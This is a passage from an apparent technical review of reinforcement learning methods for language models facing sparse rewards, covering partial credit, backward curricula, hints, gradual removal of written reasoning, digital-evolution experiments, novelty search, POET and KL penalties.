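Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested such a temporary measure on puzzles adapted from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured segments, written as a string such as RBRR for red, blue, red, red. The player builds a factory from two kinds of part. A puller removes the tape's front segment and routes the robot according to that segment's colour. A painter adds a segment to the back. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so that no model could have been trained on the solutions.

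The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence anywhere and reject it otherwise. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and solved none.

In one failed answer, the model had to design a factory that accepts tapes containing BRRR. It planned to check for B, R, R and R in turn and reject the robot at the first mismatch. This plan accepts the tape BRRR but rejects RBRRR, which also contains the sequence. A correct factory must keep checking after a mismatch and keep track of any part of the sequence it may already have found. For example, if it reads a B and then another B, the second B could still be the start of BRRR.

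Sun and colleagues trained the model on 742 other HAS puzzles. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs. They tried three rewards.

Training stalled with the binary reward alone. This set-up had no KL penalty, so a step in which every program failed produced no gradient.

With test-case credit alone, the model improved at first, but its reward levelled off after about 100 steps. Almost none of its programs passed every test.

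For the third run, Sun and colleagues took the model trained with test-case credit and switched it to the binary reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved nearly 100% of the test puzzles. On the BRRR puzzle, it now wrote a factory that returned to the right point in its search after a mismatch.

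They call the jump grokking. The word originally described networks that memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly begin to succeed on new ones. Here the training reward itself rose suddenly. They interpret the jump as the moment the model discovered the key strategy, but a steady process could produce a similar curve. Each success makes further successes more likely, so the success rate can compound. A rate that started at 0.01% and doubled every 50 steps would stay below 1% for more than 330 steps and then pass 40% before step 600.

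### Why each phase needs the other

Unlike the binary reward, test-case credit scores a program that handles most tapes correctly higher than one that will not run. It can teach the model to write valid factories in an unfamiliar language and to handle many tapes correctly, which makes the model more likely to find a complete solution by chance.

Fully correct programs can still be very rare when the reward changes. Sun and colleagues put the share below 0.01% when describing test-case credit alone, and below 1% when describing the same credit as a warm-up. With 768 programs per step, the first figure would mean at most one success about every 13 steps, and the second at most about eight per step. Either rate could be enough over a few hundred steps, because GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 16 an advantage of about +3.9.

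Test-case credit reinforces the same success much more weakly. Suppose a group of 16 contains one perfect program, seven that pass 90% of the tests and eight that pass 50%. The perfect program's advantage is about +1.4. Each of the seven nearly correct programs has an advantage of about +0.9, or +6.5 in total, so the update pushes more than four times as hard towards them as towards the perfect one. If the nearly correct programs all share a method that can never pass the last tests, like the factory that gives up at the first mismatch, training entrenches that method.

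Under the binary reward, those seven programs score 0 and the update makes them less likely. This plausibly explains why performance with test-case credit levelled off and why removing that credit helped, though Sun and colleagues did not measure the composition of their groups.

They got a similar pattern on the same puzzles with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family. They also tried a warm-up on the easier REGEX family, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct already succeeded occasionally. After 100 steps of test-case credit, binary training improved faster and more steadily than it did from scratch, where progress was slow and sometimes reversed. A warm-up can therefore also help on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds. In another REGEX run, however, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles.

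Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the long wait before the jump. In one version, they saved successful answers, and when the same puzzle came up again they added as many as three of the most recent ones to the new rollouts. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. In another version, they also showed the model the tests that its program had failed and let it continue writing. This also made the jump come earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its wrong answer even after seeing the failed tests. They suspect that both methods had problems because they trained the model on text that its current policy did not produce.

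### Where partial credit runs out

The warm-up failed on a harder family, PREPEND, in which the factory must put a sequence such as BR at the front of the tape. The share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, but the model never wrote a fully correct program, so switching to the binary reward would have left no successes to reinforce.

One likely reason these puzzles are harder is that painters can add segments only at the back. To put BR at the front, a factory can paint BR at the back and then move every original segment from the front to the back, one at a time. It also needs a way to detect when to stop, such as a marker painted in a spare colour. A program with only part of this procedure may leave nearly every tape wrong, so test-case credit would give little guidance towards the rest. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to the puzzles' difficulty and the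 model's capacity.

Partial credit is easier to earn on HAS puzzles. A flawed factory can handle many tapes correctly, and repairing one of its routes makes it handle more of them correctly. Partial credit works only if improving a failed attempt raises its score before it fully succeeds.

### Partial credit compared with an easier task

Sun and colleagues also tried to teach the model HAS with a task curriculum. The model first practised on 350 puzzles from three basic families, in which it had to recognise a tape's opening segments, recognise one exact tape, or add a sequence at the back. It then practised on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS.

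One was REGEX, in which a factory accepts tapes that fit a pattern, such as one or more copies of BRB followed by any number of RRs. The other was COMPR, in which a factory reads the tape as a binary number, with blue as 1 and red as 0, and accepts it if the number is large enough. The two families had been about equally hard for four well-known language models.

The model mastered HAS almost completely after training on REGEX, but its success rate on HAS stayed low after training on COMPR. REGEX and HAS both require a factory to keep track of how much of a pattern it has found, while COMPR concerns the size of a number. Prakash and Buvanesh had found the same thing with star graphs, where only easier graphs that taught the right search method helped with the hard ones.

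This is one comparison between two families, which may not have been equally hard for the model in training. Still, it shows a practical advantage of partial credit. Test-case credit needed only the tests that the puzzles already had, while a curriculum for HAS would have required knowing or guessing that REGEX was the right preparation. However, a curriculum can be used with a checker that gives no partial credit, as in the star-graph experiments.

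### Why some dense rewards are silent

A reward is dense if it gives feedback on many steps or degrees of success, and sparse if it depends only on the final result. Test-case credit is dense, and it helped on HAS. Prakash and Buvanesh had tried two other dense rewards on the star graphs, but neither got training started. The results differed because the feedback came from different sources.

One of these methods, VinePPO, samples continuations before and after each step and credits the step with the change in the share that succeed. This credit has the form of a potential-based bonus, with the model's own chance of success as the potential. That choice is sensible because it measures only progress towards the goal. But for a model that never succeeds, the potential is zero everywhere.

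In the ten-step task, where the model has a 30% chance of getting each step right, the method can measure progress only at points the model rarely reaches. After one correct step, a continuation succeeds with probability 0.3^9, or about 2 in 100,000, so all 16 continuations will almost certainly fail and the step will earn no reward. After seven correct steps, continuations succeed often enough to measure, but the model gets that far in only about one in 4,600 attempts.

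A checker that graded each step could instead give credit for the 30% of attempts in which the first step is correct, whatever the model did afterwards. Test cases also allow partial credit, because the checker can test whether a program accepts RBRRR even if the program isn't perfect.

The other method, progress rewards, replaces the model's own continuations with those of a second model, called the prover. If the prover also fails from every point, the steps again earn no credit. A stronger prover can fix this, but a very strong one may succeed whether or not the last step was any good, so its success rate is a poor measure of the step's quality. The method's inventors therefore recommend a moderately strong prover that solves problems in roughly the same way as the model in training. As the star-graph experiments showed, the model can fail to learn anything even when the prover gives plenty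 of non-zero credit.

Each source of credit has a weakness. A model's chance of success is the right thing to increase, but nobody can estimate it when the model always fails. Test cases give information from the first attempt, but they measure something that only resembles the goal. For a task with no tests and no way to check individual steps, such as a proof in ordinary prose, someone would first have to build a grader, and the model might learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

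### Twelve milestones on the way to a diamond

Finding a diamond in the video game *Minecraft* became a standard test of learning from rare rewards. The player has to gather wood, make tools from it, use them to mine stone and then iron, and make an iron pickaxe before digging out a diamond. A player acting at random would almost never get that far. In *Nature* in 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their algorithm DreamerV3 was the first to find a diamond from scratch without human data or a curriculum. DreamerV3 learns to predict how its environment will respond to its actions and practises in the situations it predicts.

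The agent earned rewards on the way to the diamond. It received one point for each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and the diamond. An attempt that ended with an iron pickaxe but no diamond could score 11 out of 12.

Each item counted only once per episode, so the agent could not keep making planks for more points, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. The agent kept its points even if it never found a diamond, so the reward was not a potential-based bonus with zero potential at the end. In principle, this could have made a safe route to the iron pickaxe more attractive than a risky attempt at the diamond. The conflict was limited because the agent needed the earlier items to get the later ones.

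The milestone points also stayed in place throughout training, whereas Sun and colleagues withdrew their test-case credit. DreamerV3's success therefore does not show that an agent can find diamonds when only the diamond earns reward. The milestones were not enough by themselves, either. Hafner and colleagues gave several other learning algorithms the same rewards, and some got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

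## Supplying part of the solution and then withdrawing it

A trainer can use easier tasks or partial credit without knowing how to solve the target task. If a solution is available, the trainer can also give the model most of it and let the model finish, then supply less and less until the model solves the whole task alone. The reward can stay binary throughout, given only for a correct final answer.

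### Starting near the end

If the trainer supplies the first nine steps of the ten-step task, the model succeeds 30% of the time, and a group of 16 rollouts contains both successes and failures 99.7% of the time. GRPO can therefore train the last step immediately.

Suppose practice raises the model's reliability on that step to 95%. The trainer now supplies only eight steps. Only one of the two remaining steps is new to the model, so it succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.95, or 28.5%. When it has to start from the beginning, it has practised nine steps, and its chance of success is 0.3 × 0.95^9, or about 19%. More than 96% of groups then contain a success. This method, called a backward or reverse curriculum, replaces one search that succeeds 6 times in a million with ten searches that each succeed at least 19% of the time.

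The idea comes from robotics and games. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robot arms to fit a ring over a peg and to turn a key in a lock. The method used one example of the finished state and no demonstrations. The arm made short random movements from that state, and the positions it reached became new starting points. After each round of training, the method kept the starting points from which the arm succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time and explored around those. It also reused some older starting points so that the arm would not forget what it had learned.

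When the arm instead trained from positions all over the work area, it succeeded about 10% of the time on the ring task and 2% on the key task, almost always because it had started very close to the goal. With the backward curriculum, it learned to succeed from a wide range of distant positions. But the method requires putting the arm in any chosen state, which is easy only in simulation. It also requires a task that random movements can partly undo. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, add that the starting points may be unrepresentative, which can slow the expansion or make the policy overfit.

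Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, took their starting points from a recorded game instead. They first tried the idea on a toy problem in which an agent walks along *N* positions. At each position, one action moves it forward and the other makes it fall and start again. Random play needs about 2^*N* steps to find the reward at the far end, whereas a backward curriculum needs a number proportional to *N*². With 20 positions, 2^*N* is about a million and *N*² is 400.

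In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen recorded one game with a score of 71,500 and started their agent near the end of it. They moved the start earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the recorded score for the rest of the game. Playing from the beginning, the trained agent scored 74,500. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that Salimans and Chen had not known would reappear after a time. The agent could beat the recorded game because it was rewarded for its score, not for copying. When the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, though, its average score fell to 10,000.

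### Adjusting the help for each problem

A trainer can easily start a language model partway through a task by adding the beginning of a solution to the question. Deciding how much to add is harder, because problems differ in length and difficulty.

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, let the model's reward decide, separately for each problem. Their algorithm, AdaBack (short for adaptive backtracking), keeps a lower and an upper limit on the share of each solution to reveal. The limits start at 0 and 1. Each time a problem comes up, AdaBack takes these steps:

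1. It picks a share ρ at random between the two limits and shows the model that much of the solution, from the beginning.
2. It samples a group of continuations (eight in the experiments), scores them and updates the model with GRPO.
3. If the average reward is below a threshold τ, it raises the lower limit to ρ, so the model gets more help next time.
4. If the average reward is τ or higher, it reduces the upper limit to ρ and resets the lower limit to 0, so the model gets less help next time.

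In the main experiments, τ is 0.5. If AdaBack first reveals 60% of a solution and two of the eight continuations succeed, it will reveal between 60% and 100% next time. If it then reveals 80% and six succeed, it will next reveal between 0% and 80%. The upper limit keeps falling as the model improves.

AdaBack reveals none of the solution one time in ten, whatever the limits are. Without this rule, the model learned more slowly and got too little practice at solving problems unaided, which is how Amani and colleagues tested it. The limits for a new problem are initially based on a running average over other problems. In a very large training set, where each problem comes up only a few times, the amount of help therefore depends mostly on this average.

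### The parity experiment

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. In a parity task, the learner has to predict the parity of certain bits without being told which ones. A partial answer gives it little to learn from. If three bits matter and the learner has found two, the third still makes the parity 0 or 1 equally often, so the learner's predictions are no better than guesses.

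Amani and colleagues built a chain of such tasks. The model receives 16 bits and must reply with 16 pairs of bits, Y and Z. It can choose each Y freely, but each Z must be the parity of three bits: the Y beside it, the input bit at the same position, and the previous Z (which counts as 0 for the first pair). If the input begins 1, 0 and the model chooses 0 and then 1 for Y, the correct values of Z are 1 and then 0. A model that guesses gets all 16 values of Z right once in 65,536 attempts on average.

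Llama 3.2 1B was given only 1,024 worked examples, which it first learned to imitate through SFT. This taught it the format but not the rule. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a fully correct answer earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect answer in the right format earned 0.1. The reward stayed at 0.1 under standard reinforcement learning, but with AdaBack the model learned the whole task in fewer than 700 iterations.

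When AdaBack reveals everything except the last pair, a guess is right half the time, so nearly every group of eight contains both successes and failures. It also helps that the model can choose Y freely, because it can try both values after the same revealed text, and changing Y always changes the correct Z. This comparison shows that Y is one of the bits that matter, which leaves only two to find. Theoretical work suggests that finding two is possible with far fewer examples. SFT doesn't allow this comparison because each example contains only one choice of Y.

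Amani and colleagues designed this task so that imitation and direct training would fail. It shows that a backward curriculum can teach an entire task when training without one teaches nothing, but it doesn't show how often real tasks are like this.

### Results on mathematics

They also tested AdaBack on GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH and DeepScaleR (harder mathematics problems). The models were Llama 3 base models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives their final test accuracy in per cent.

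| Training | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 3B | MATH, 1B | MATH, 3B | DeepScaleR, 1B | DeepScaleR, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 7.9 | 63.7 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 72.7 | 7.4 | 17.7 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| AdaBack only | 39.2 | 73.3 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 9.0 | 10.6 |
| SFT, then AdaBack | 43.2 | 70.7 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

The comparison with plain reinforcement learning favors AdaBack, because plain reinforcement learning doesn't use the worked solutions. SFT followed by reinforcement learning does use them, and AdaBack alone scores only 0.6 to 2.5 points higher. So on these benchmarks, having the solutions sometimes matters much more than revealing them gradually.

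AdaBack helped more on a version of GSM8K that joins two problems into one. Plain reinforcement learning scored 0% with both models. SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 6.9% with the smaller model and 42.7% with the larger one, while AdaBack alone scored 8.5% and 49.2%. AdaBack gave no benefit when Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct trained on MATH, because that model soon solved nearly all the training problems anyway.

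AdaBack, which adjusts the help for each problem, did not always beat R3, an earlier method that Zhiheng Xi and colleagues introduced in 2024. R3 cuts every solution into pieces and trains on all the resulting starting points together. On the parity task, R3's reward was still about 0.8 after 16,000 iterations. On DeepScaleR with the smaller model, AdaBack scored 9.0% and R3 6.6%, but on GSM8K, R3 was ahead by 41.5% to 39.2%. Amani and colleagues think R3 did better on GSM8K because the solutions divide neatly into lines, so R3 can cut between steps, while AdaBack may cut in the middle of one.

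### Hints in place of a backward curriculum

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gives each hard problem one fixed hint, the opening of a human-written solution, instead of gradually shortening the hint. It trains the model on equal numbers of problems with and without their hints, so the model practises unaided from the beginning.

Their hard problems are ones that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all of 128 attempts. For each problem, they tried openings of the human solution of several lengths as hints and kept the shortest one from which the model succeeded at least once. The model is trained only on the text it writes after the hint, so it does not learn to imitate the human solution. Its best scores on two recent mathematics competitions were 58% for a single attempt and 83% for pass@16, up from 48% and 77% before training. Some of that gain might have come from ordinary reinforcement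 learning without hints.

Qu and colleagues also compared hints with easier problems. When they mixed 256 easy problems with 256 hard ones, the model made faster progress on the hard problems at first but ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on the hard ones alone. In a smaller experiment, they trained the model on one hard problem plus a second problem. Progress on the hard problem slowed when the second was an unrelated easy problem and sped up when it was a copy of the hard problem with a hint. Both second problems supplied reward, and the model started with similar success rates on them, but only the hinted copy gave it practice at solving the hard problem.

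The easy problems that helped in the star-graph experiments shared a search method with the hard ones, but two mathematics problems may have little in common. A hint avoids the need to find a related task.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, object that supplying the start of a solution forces the model down one path, so they add written hints to the question instead. The model gets no hints for the first 15% of training, because it can learn to solve many of the initially difficult problems without help. After that, if every rollout on a problem still fails, the method tries hints in order of increasing detail. The first names the relevant concept or formula, the next outlines a plan, and the last gives a concrete step of the calculation. As soon as a hint leads to a correct answer, that answer replaces one of the failures in the group, so that GRPO has a success to learn from.

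With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 45.2% with ordinary GRPO to 50.9%. On AIME 2024, the score rose from 30.0% to 43.3%, a difference of four problems out of 30. Four other models gained 2.7 to 3.9 points on average. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the hints from correct solutions, so these gains also depend on information that ordinary GRPO did not have.

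### Teaching at the boundary

Cai and colleagues supply complete solutions, but only to a few problems near the limit of the model's ability. To find that limit, they sample 256 answers to every training problem and repeat this three times. They call a problem Frontier if the first correct answer comes after more than 32 attempts on average, and Beyond if no answer is correct.

A stronger teacher model then writes solutions to some problems of both kinds, and the student learns to imitate them through SFT. The student then trains with GRPO on a range of problems, including enough that it can sometimes solve. Cai and colleagues repeat the whole cycle three times and locate the boundary again each time. They describe choosing 20 problems per round for the teacher, but their records show between 20 and 43.

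The paper tests five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. With Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary GRPO did better on two of the three tests. The single-attempt results are less reliable, because the paper gives two scores for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 after the curriculum, 63.9% and 46.1%.

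It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the curriculum and how much from the teacher, because ordinary GRPO had no teacher and the comparison therefore changes both at once. Separating the two effects would have required one run with the teacher's solutions but no reinforcement learning, and another with the same three rounds but no teacher. A third run, with solutions to randomly chosen problems, would have tested whether it matters that the problems lie near the boundary. Cai and colleagues also do not name the teacher, so readers cannot tell how much stronger it was than the students.

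The students may also have learned to finish their answers and put them in the right form, which is simpler than learning new mathematics. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 15.2% of MATH500 problems on its first attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 83.9% for an earlier DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. Such a low starting score suggests that the 8B model often ran out of space or gave its answer in the wrong form. If so, a few dozen tidy examples could have raised its score by fixing those problems.

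AdaBack gives a cleaner comparison, because its main baseline was trained on the same solutions. On the parity task, the curriculum accounts for the whole improvement, since SFT and reinforcement learning failed with the same 1,024 examples. On ordinary mathematics problems, the measured gain from the curriculum was at most a few points for models that had not been through SFT. Cai and colleagues' 9.8 points could therefore come much more from the teacher than from the choice of problems.

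### Removing written steps

The help that a trainer withdraws can also be the model's own chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before its answer. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, used this method to teach a small model to multiply without writing out the steps.

Deng and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, to write out long multiplication before giving the result. They then deleted the first token of the working from the training examples, continued training, deleted the next token, and so on until only the question and answer remained. The resulting model got 99% of products of two 9-digit numbers right, although the working removed for these was 246 tokens long. When they trained the model on answers alone, it got none of the 9-digit products right and only 29% of products of two 4-digit numbers. Gradual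 withdrawal made this difference even though all the training was SFT, so the model never faced a zero-reward barrier.

The method was less successful on GSM8K. Mistral 7B scored 38% when trained on answers alone, 51% after gradual removal, and 68% when it could still write out its reasoning.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues, including Deng and Shieber, report that a model trained this way computes products of pairs of digits internally and retrieves them for later digits of the answer. Ordinary training converges on a solution that lacks these long-range connections. They also taught a model to multiply without any written steps by adding a training objective that made it track the running sum. The written steps therefore seem to help by leading the model to useful intermediate results, which other methods can also do.

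### How withdrawal fails

Removing help too fast can bring back the original problem. Suppose the model in the ten-step task has learned the last step to 95% reliability, and the trainer goes straight from supplying nine steps to five. The model now has to get four unpractised steps right as well, so it succeeds less than 1% of the time, and only about 12% of groups contain a success. Salimans and Chen tried moving the start back on a fixed schedule, but found that on a game as hard as *Montezuma's Revenge* they had to wait until the agent was ready.

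Deng and colleagues saw a similar effect in supervised training. Each deletion caused a jump in the model's error, because the model had never been trained without that token. On 7-digit multiplication, removing 16 tokens per pass through the data worked less well than removing 8. They made the changes less abrupt by occasionally deleting extra tokens ahead of schedule. They also reset the optimiser, which sets the size of each update, because its statistics dated from before the deletion.

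Removing the written steps gradually does not always teach a model to work without them. GPT-2 Small could not learn 11-digit multiplication with every step removed. When it kept some of the steps, it was more than 70% accurate and ran four times as fast as with all of them.

The model's own first steps may also not lead to the places where it practised. Salimans and Chen's agent could rarely reproduce the exact situations in the recording, so it had to apply what it had learned to similar ones. This worked in *Montezuma's Revenge* but much less well in two other Atari games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*. The same problem arises when a language model has learned to continue from a polished human opening but starts its own solutions differently.

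Qu and colleagues suspected that their hints worked partly because the model restated and checked the supplied steps, and so practised reasoning that it could also produce without a hint. To test this, they told the model in one run to continue without repeating or referring to anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with a hint but fewer without one. Since the aim was to solve problems without hints, a trainer who measured success only on hinted problems would have mistaken this for progress.

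## Relaxing training pressure so that intermediate skills survive

Easier tasks, partial credit and hints all help a model earn reward sooner. Relaxing training pressure is meant to preserve skills that lower the reward at first, such as working through a problem when a quick guess scores better. The most direct tests of what happens to skills before they increase reward come from digital evolution, where researchers can record every step between a simple program and a complex one.

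### Evolving a logic function

Avida is a software platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processor time. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but do nothing else. A program gained speed if it read in 32-bit strings and output the correct result of any of nine logic functions. Each of the two simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever two input strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. The reward for each function was binary, so an output with a single wrong bit earned nothing.

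EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned a reward, but in none of 50 when only EQU did. The EQU-only populations failed despite trying more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones each, compared with 12.2 million in the other populations. They tried more because their programs tended to be shorter and copied themselves faster.

No single simpler function was essential for evolving EQU. Lenski and colleagues set up 36 more environments, each with one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, and ran ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment and in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% when every function was rewarded, a difference that could be due to chance.

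The simpler functions helped because EQU reused their parts. In one population that Lenski and colleagues studied closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. It needed 35 of them for EQU, and 22 of those 35 for simpler functions as well. The experiment therefore supports rewarding intermediate skills more than removing pressure. The case for relaxation comes from the route that some populations took.

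### Steps that do harm at first

In the closely studied population, 111 steps led from the ancestor to EQU. Of these, 45 made the program reproduce faster, 48 made no difference and 18 slowed it down. Most of the harmful steps reduced the rate of reproduction by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these destroyed a simpler function, and only two programs ever had the resulting code, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation in the new program, EQU disappeared.

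Five of the 23 successful populations had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU, and in three of them EQU depended on it. Three cases are too few to show whether harmful steps matter much in general, so Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) compared ordinary populations with populations in which the software blocked harmful mutations (*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*). They found that the ordinary populations became significantly fitter in the long run, because some harmful mutations gave access to complex functions that the other populations could not reach.

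Covert's doctoral dissertation, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010), explains how the blocking worked. The software ran each new program on a test processor before releasing it and compared its expected rate of reproduction with its parent's. If a mutation was harmful, the software either undid it or replaced it with a different mutation. Replacement was a necessary check because undoing harmful mutations also lowers the overall mutation rate. Covert tried five versions of the blocking, with 50 populations in each, and the ordinary populations did better than all five. Blocking only lethal mutations made no significant difference, as expected, since a program that cannot reproduce has no descendants.

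In one population, a mutation shortened the routine programs used to copy themselves. It gave them a small advantage and spread widely, but it made EQU difficult or even impossible to evolve. The population evolved EQU after a harmful mutation replaced this shortcut.

Few harmful mutations turn out to be useful, and Covert writes that nobody can predict which ones will. Covert and colleagues also found that raising or lowering the mutation rate substantially reduced or eliminated the benefit. One likely reason is that a harmful mutation has to combine with the mutation that makes it useful before selection removes it. This rarely happens when mutations are scarce, while very frequent mutations also damage what already works.

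### Searching for novelty instead of the goal

Blocking harmful steps fails because the route to a goal sometimes leads away from it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. The only way out is to push the fingers further in. Their method, novelty search, ignores the goal and selects whatever behaves differently from what came before. A behaviour *x* gets the score

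ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × (the sum of the distances from *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours)

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were new when they first appeared. A behaviour far from all of them scores highly, whether or not it is useful.

Lehman and Stanley tested this in mazes, using simulated robots steered by evolving neural networks. In ordinary runs, robots scored more for finishing closer to the goal. In novelty runs, they scored more for finishing far from where other robots had finished. In a third set, selection was random. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the only open route first led away from it.

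| Maze | Novelty search | Distance to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 39 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 runs | 2 of 100 runs | not tested |

On the hard maze, rewarding progress toward the goal was no better than choosing at random. Even on the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many attempts as rewarding progress did.

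The last row shows where undirected search fails. With the outer walls gone, a robot could always finish somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction, which taught it nothing about mazes. Novelty search worked inside the walls because few kinds of new behaviour were possible there, and most required steering around obstacles. It also depended on a well-chosen measure of behaviour. The experimenters compared robots by where they finished, which makes sense for a task about reaching a place, so their knowledge of the task still guided the search.

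### Many paths at once

POET abandons the fixed target but keeps the reward. Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, applied it to a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross gaps, stumps and rough ground. POET keeps up to 20 obstacle courses, each with its own neural network to control the walker, and repeats three operations:

1. It makes new courses by slightly changing the obstacles on courses where the walker already does well. It keeps a new course only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 there, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial.
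2. It trains each network on its own course.
3. It regularly tries the networks on one another's courses. If a visiting network does better than the resident one, a copy of it takes over.

Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new networks directly on each. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230, but the new networks' best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. Walkers lose 100 points for falling, so they learned to move forward and then stop in front of the first difficult obstacle.

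A second control used a hand-made path from flat ground to the target course, with the obstacles growing by a step each time the network's score reached 200. This often worked on the least difficult courses but failed on the harder ones. In a third control, POET ran without copying networks between courses, and it never produced and solved a course in the hardest category.

In one example, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward on its knees. POET copied its network to a course with small stumps, where crouching made the walker stumble, and it eventually learned to stand and jump. When POET copied this network back to the flat course, the walker there stood up for the first time and eventually scored 349. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Copying helped because standing was useful on the course with stumps, while nothing on flat ground had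 made it worth learning.

The comparison with the hand-made path has two weaknesses. POET had already solved the target courses, and it cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The control also received only as much training as POET used on the successful line of courses and networks, not counting the many other lines POET trained at the same time. The result shows that a single sequence of gradually harder tasks can miss skills that a branching search finds, but it does not show that branching requires less training.

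### One model is not a population

These experiments relied on keeping several versions at once. In Avida, two programs carried the harmful mutation that led to EQU while thousands of others continued without it. A language model in training normally has one set of parameters, so a change that makes it worse affects the only copy. A trainer could imitate POET by saving and training several copies, but each additional copy requires more compute.

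Mutations are also random, so some make a program worse, whereas GRPO moves the model in the direction that raises reward on its samples and does not take harmful steps at random. But GRPO can change millions of parameters together, and some gaps that evolution must cross one mutation at a time may not be gaps for a neural network. A model can also keep using an inferior method in a small share of its answers, which is the closest it comes to having a population.

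The evolutionary results therefore cannot show how much relaxing training pressure would help a language model, but they suggest looking for pressures that remove a behaviour before it can earn reward. In RLVR, the most likely ones are the penalty for diverging from the reference model, the limit on answer length and the gradual loss of variety in the samples.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

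The penalty that holds a model close to its reference copy is a KL divergence, usually the average, over answers written by the model in training, of

log(probability under the current model ÷ probability under the reference model)

A constant β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Some algorithms subtract this penalty from the reward at every token, while GRPO adds it to the training loss (*Logic-RL*, 2025).

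If training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, the best possible policy has a simple form:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

This policy multiplies the reference probability of every answer with a reward of 0 by the same factor, so a failed answer with nine correct steps out of ten gains nothing relative to gibberish. If an earlier stage of training made nearly correct answers more common, the penalty pushes their probability back down until they start to succeed.

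The formula also limits how often the model can succeed, because a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). In the ten-step task, the model initially succeeds about 6 times in a million attempts. With β = 0.2, the best policy succeeds only about 0.09% of the time, compared with about 12% for β = 0.1 and almost always for β = 0.05. These figures assume that the penalty is summed over the answer's tokens. Averaging it over the tokens makes it much weaker.

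*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that this form of the penalty, known as reverse KL, confines a model to reasoning that the reference model could already produce. It proposes forward KL instead, which averages over the reference model's answers. Suppose the reference model writes a certain solution once in a million attempts, and the trained model writes it half the time, with the probability of every other answer halved. Reverse KL is then about 6.2, while forward KL is about 0.7. Forward KL mainly penalizes a model for abandoning what it used to do and adds little penalty for new behavior. But "confines" is too strong in most cases, since a language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero. Reverse KL discourages solutions that the reference model rarely writes, and how strongly it does so depends on β.

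A simpler option is to drop the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) does this, arguing that a model learning to write long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Sun and colleagues also left the penalty out of their Manufactoria runs.

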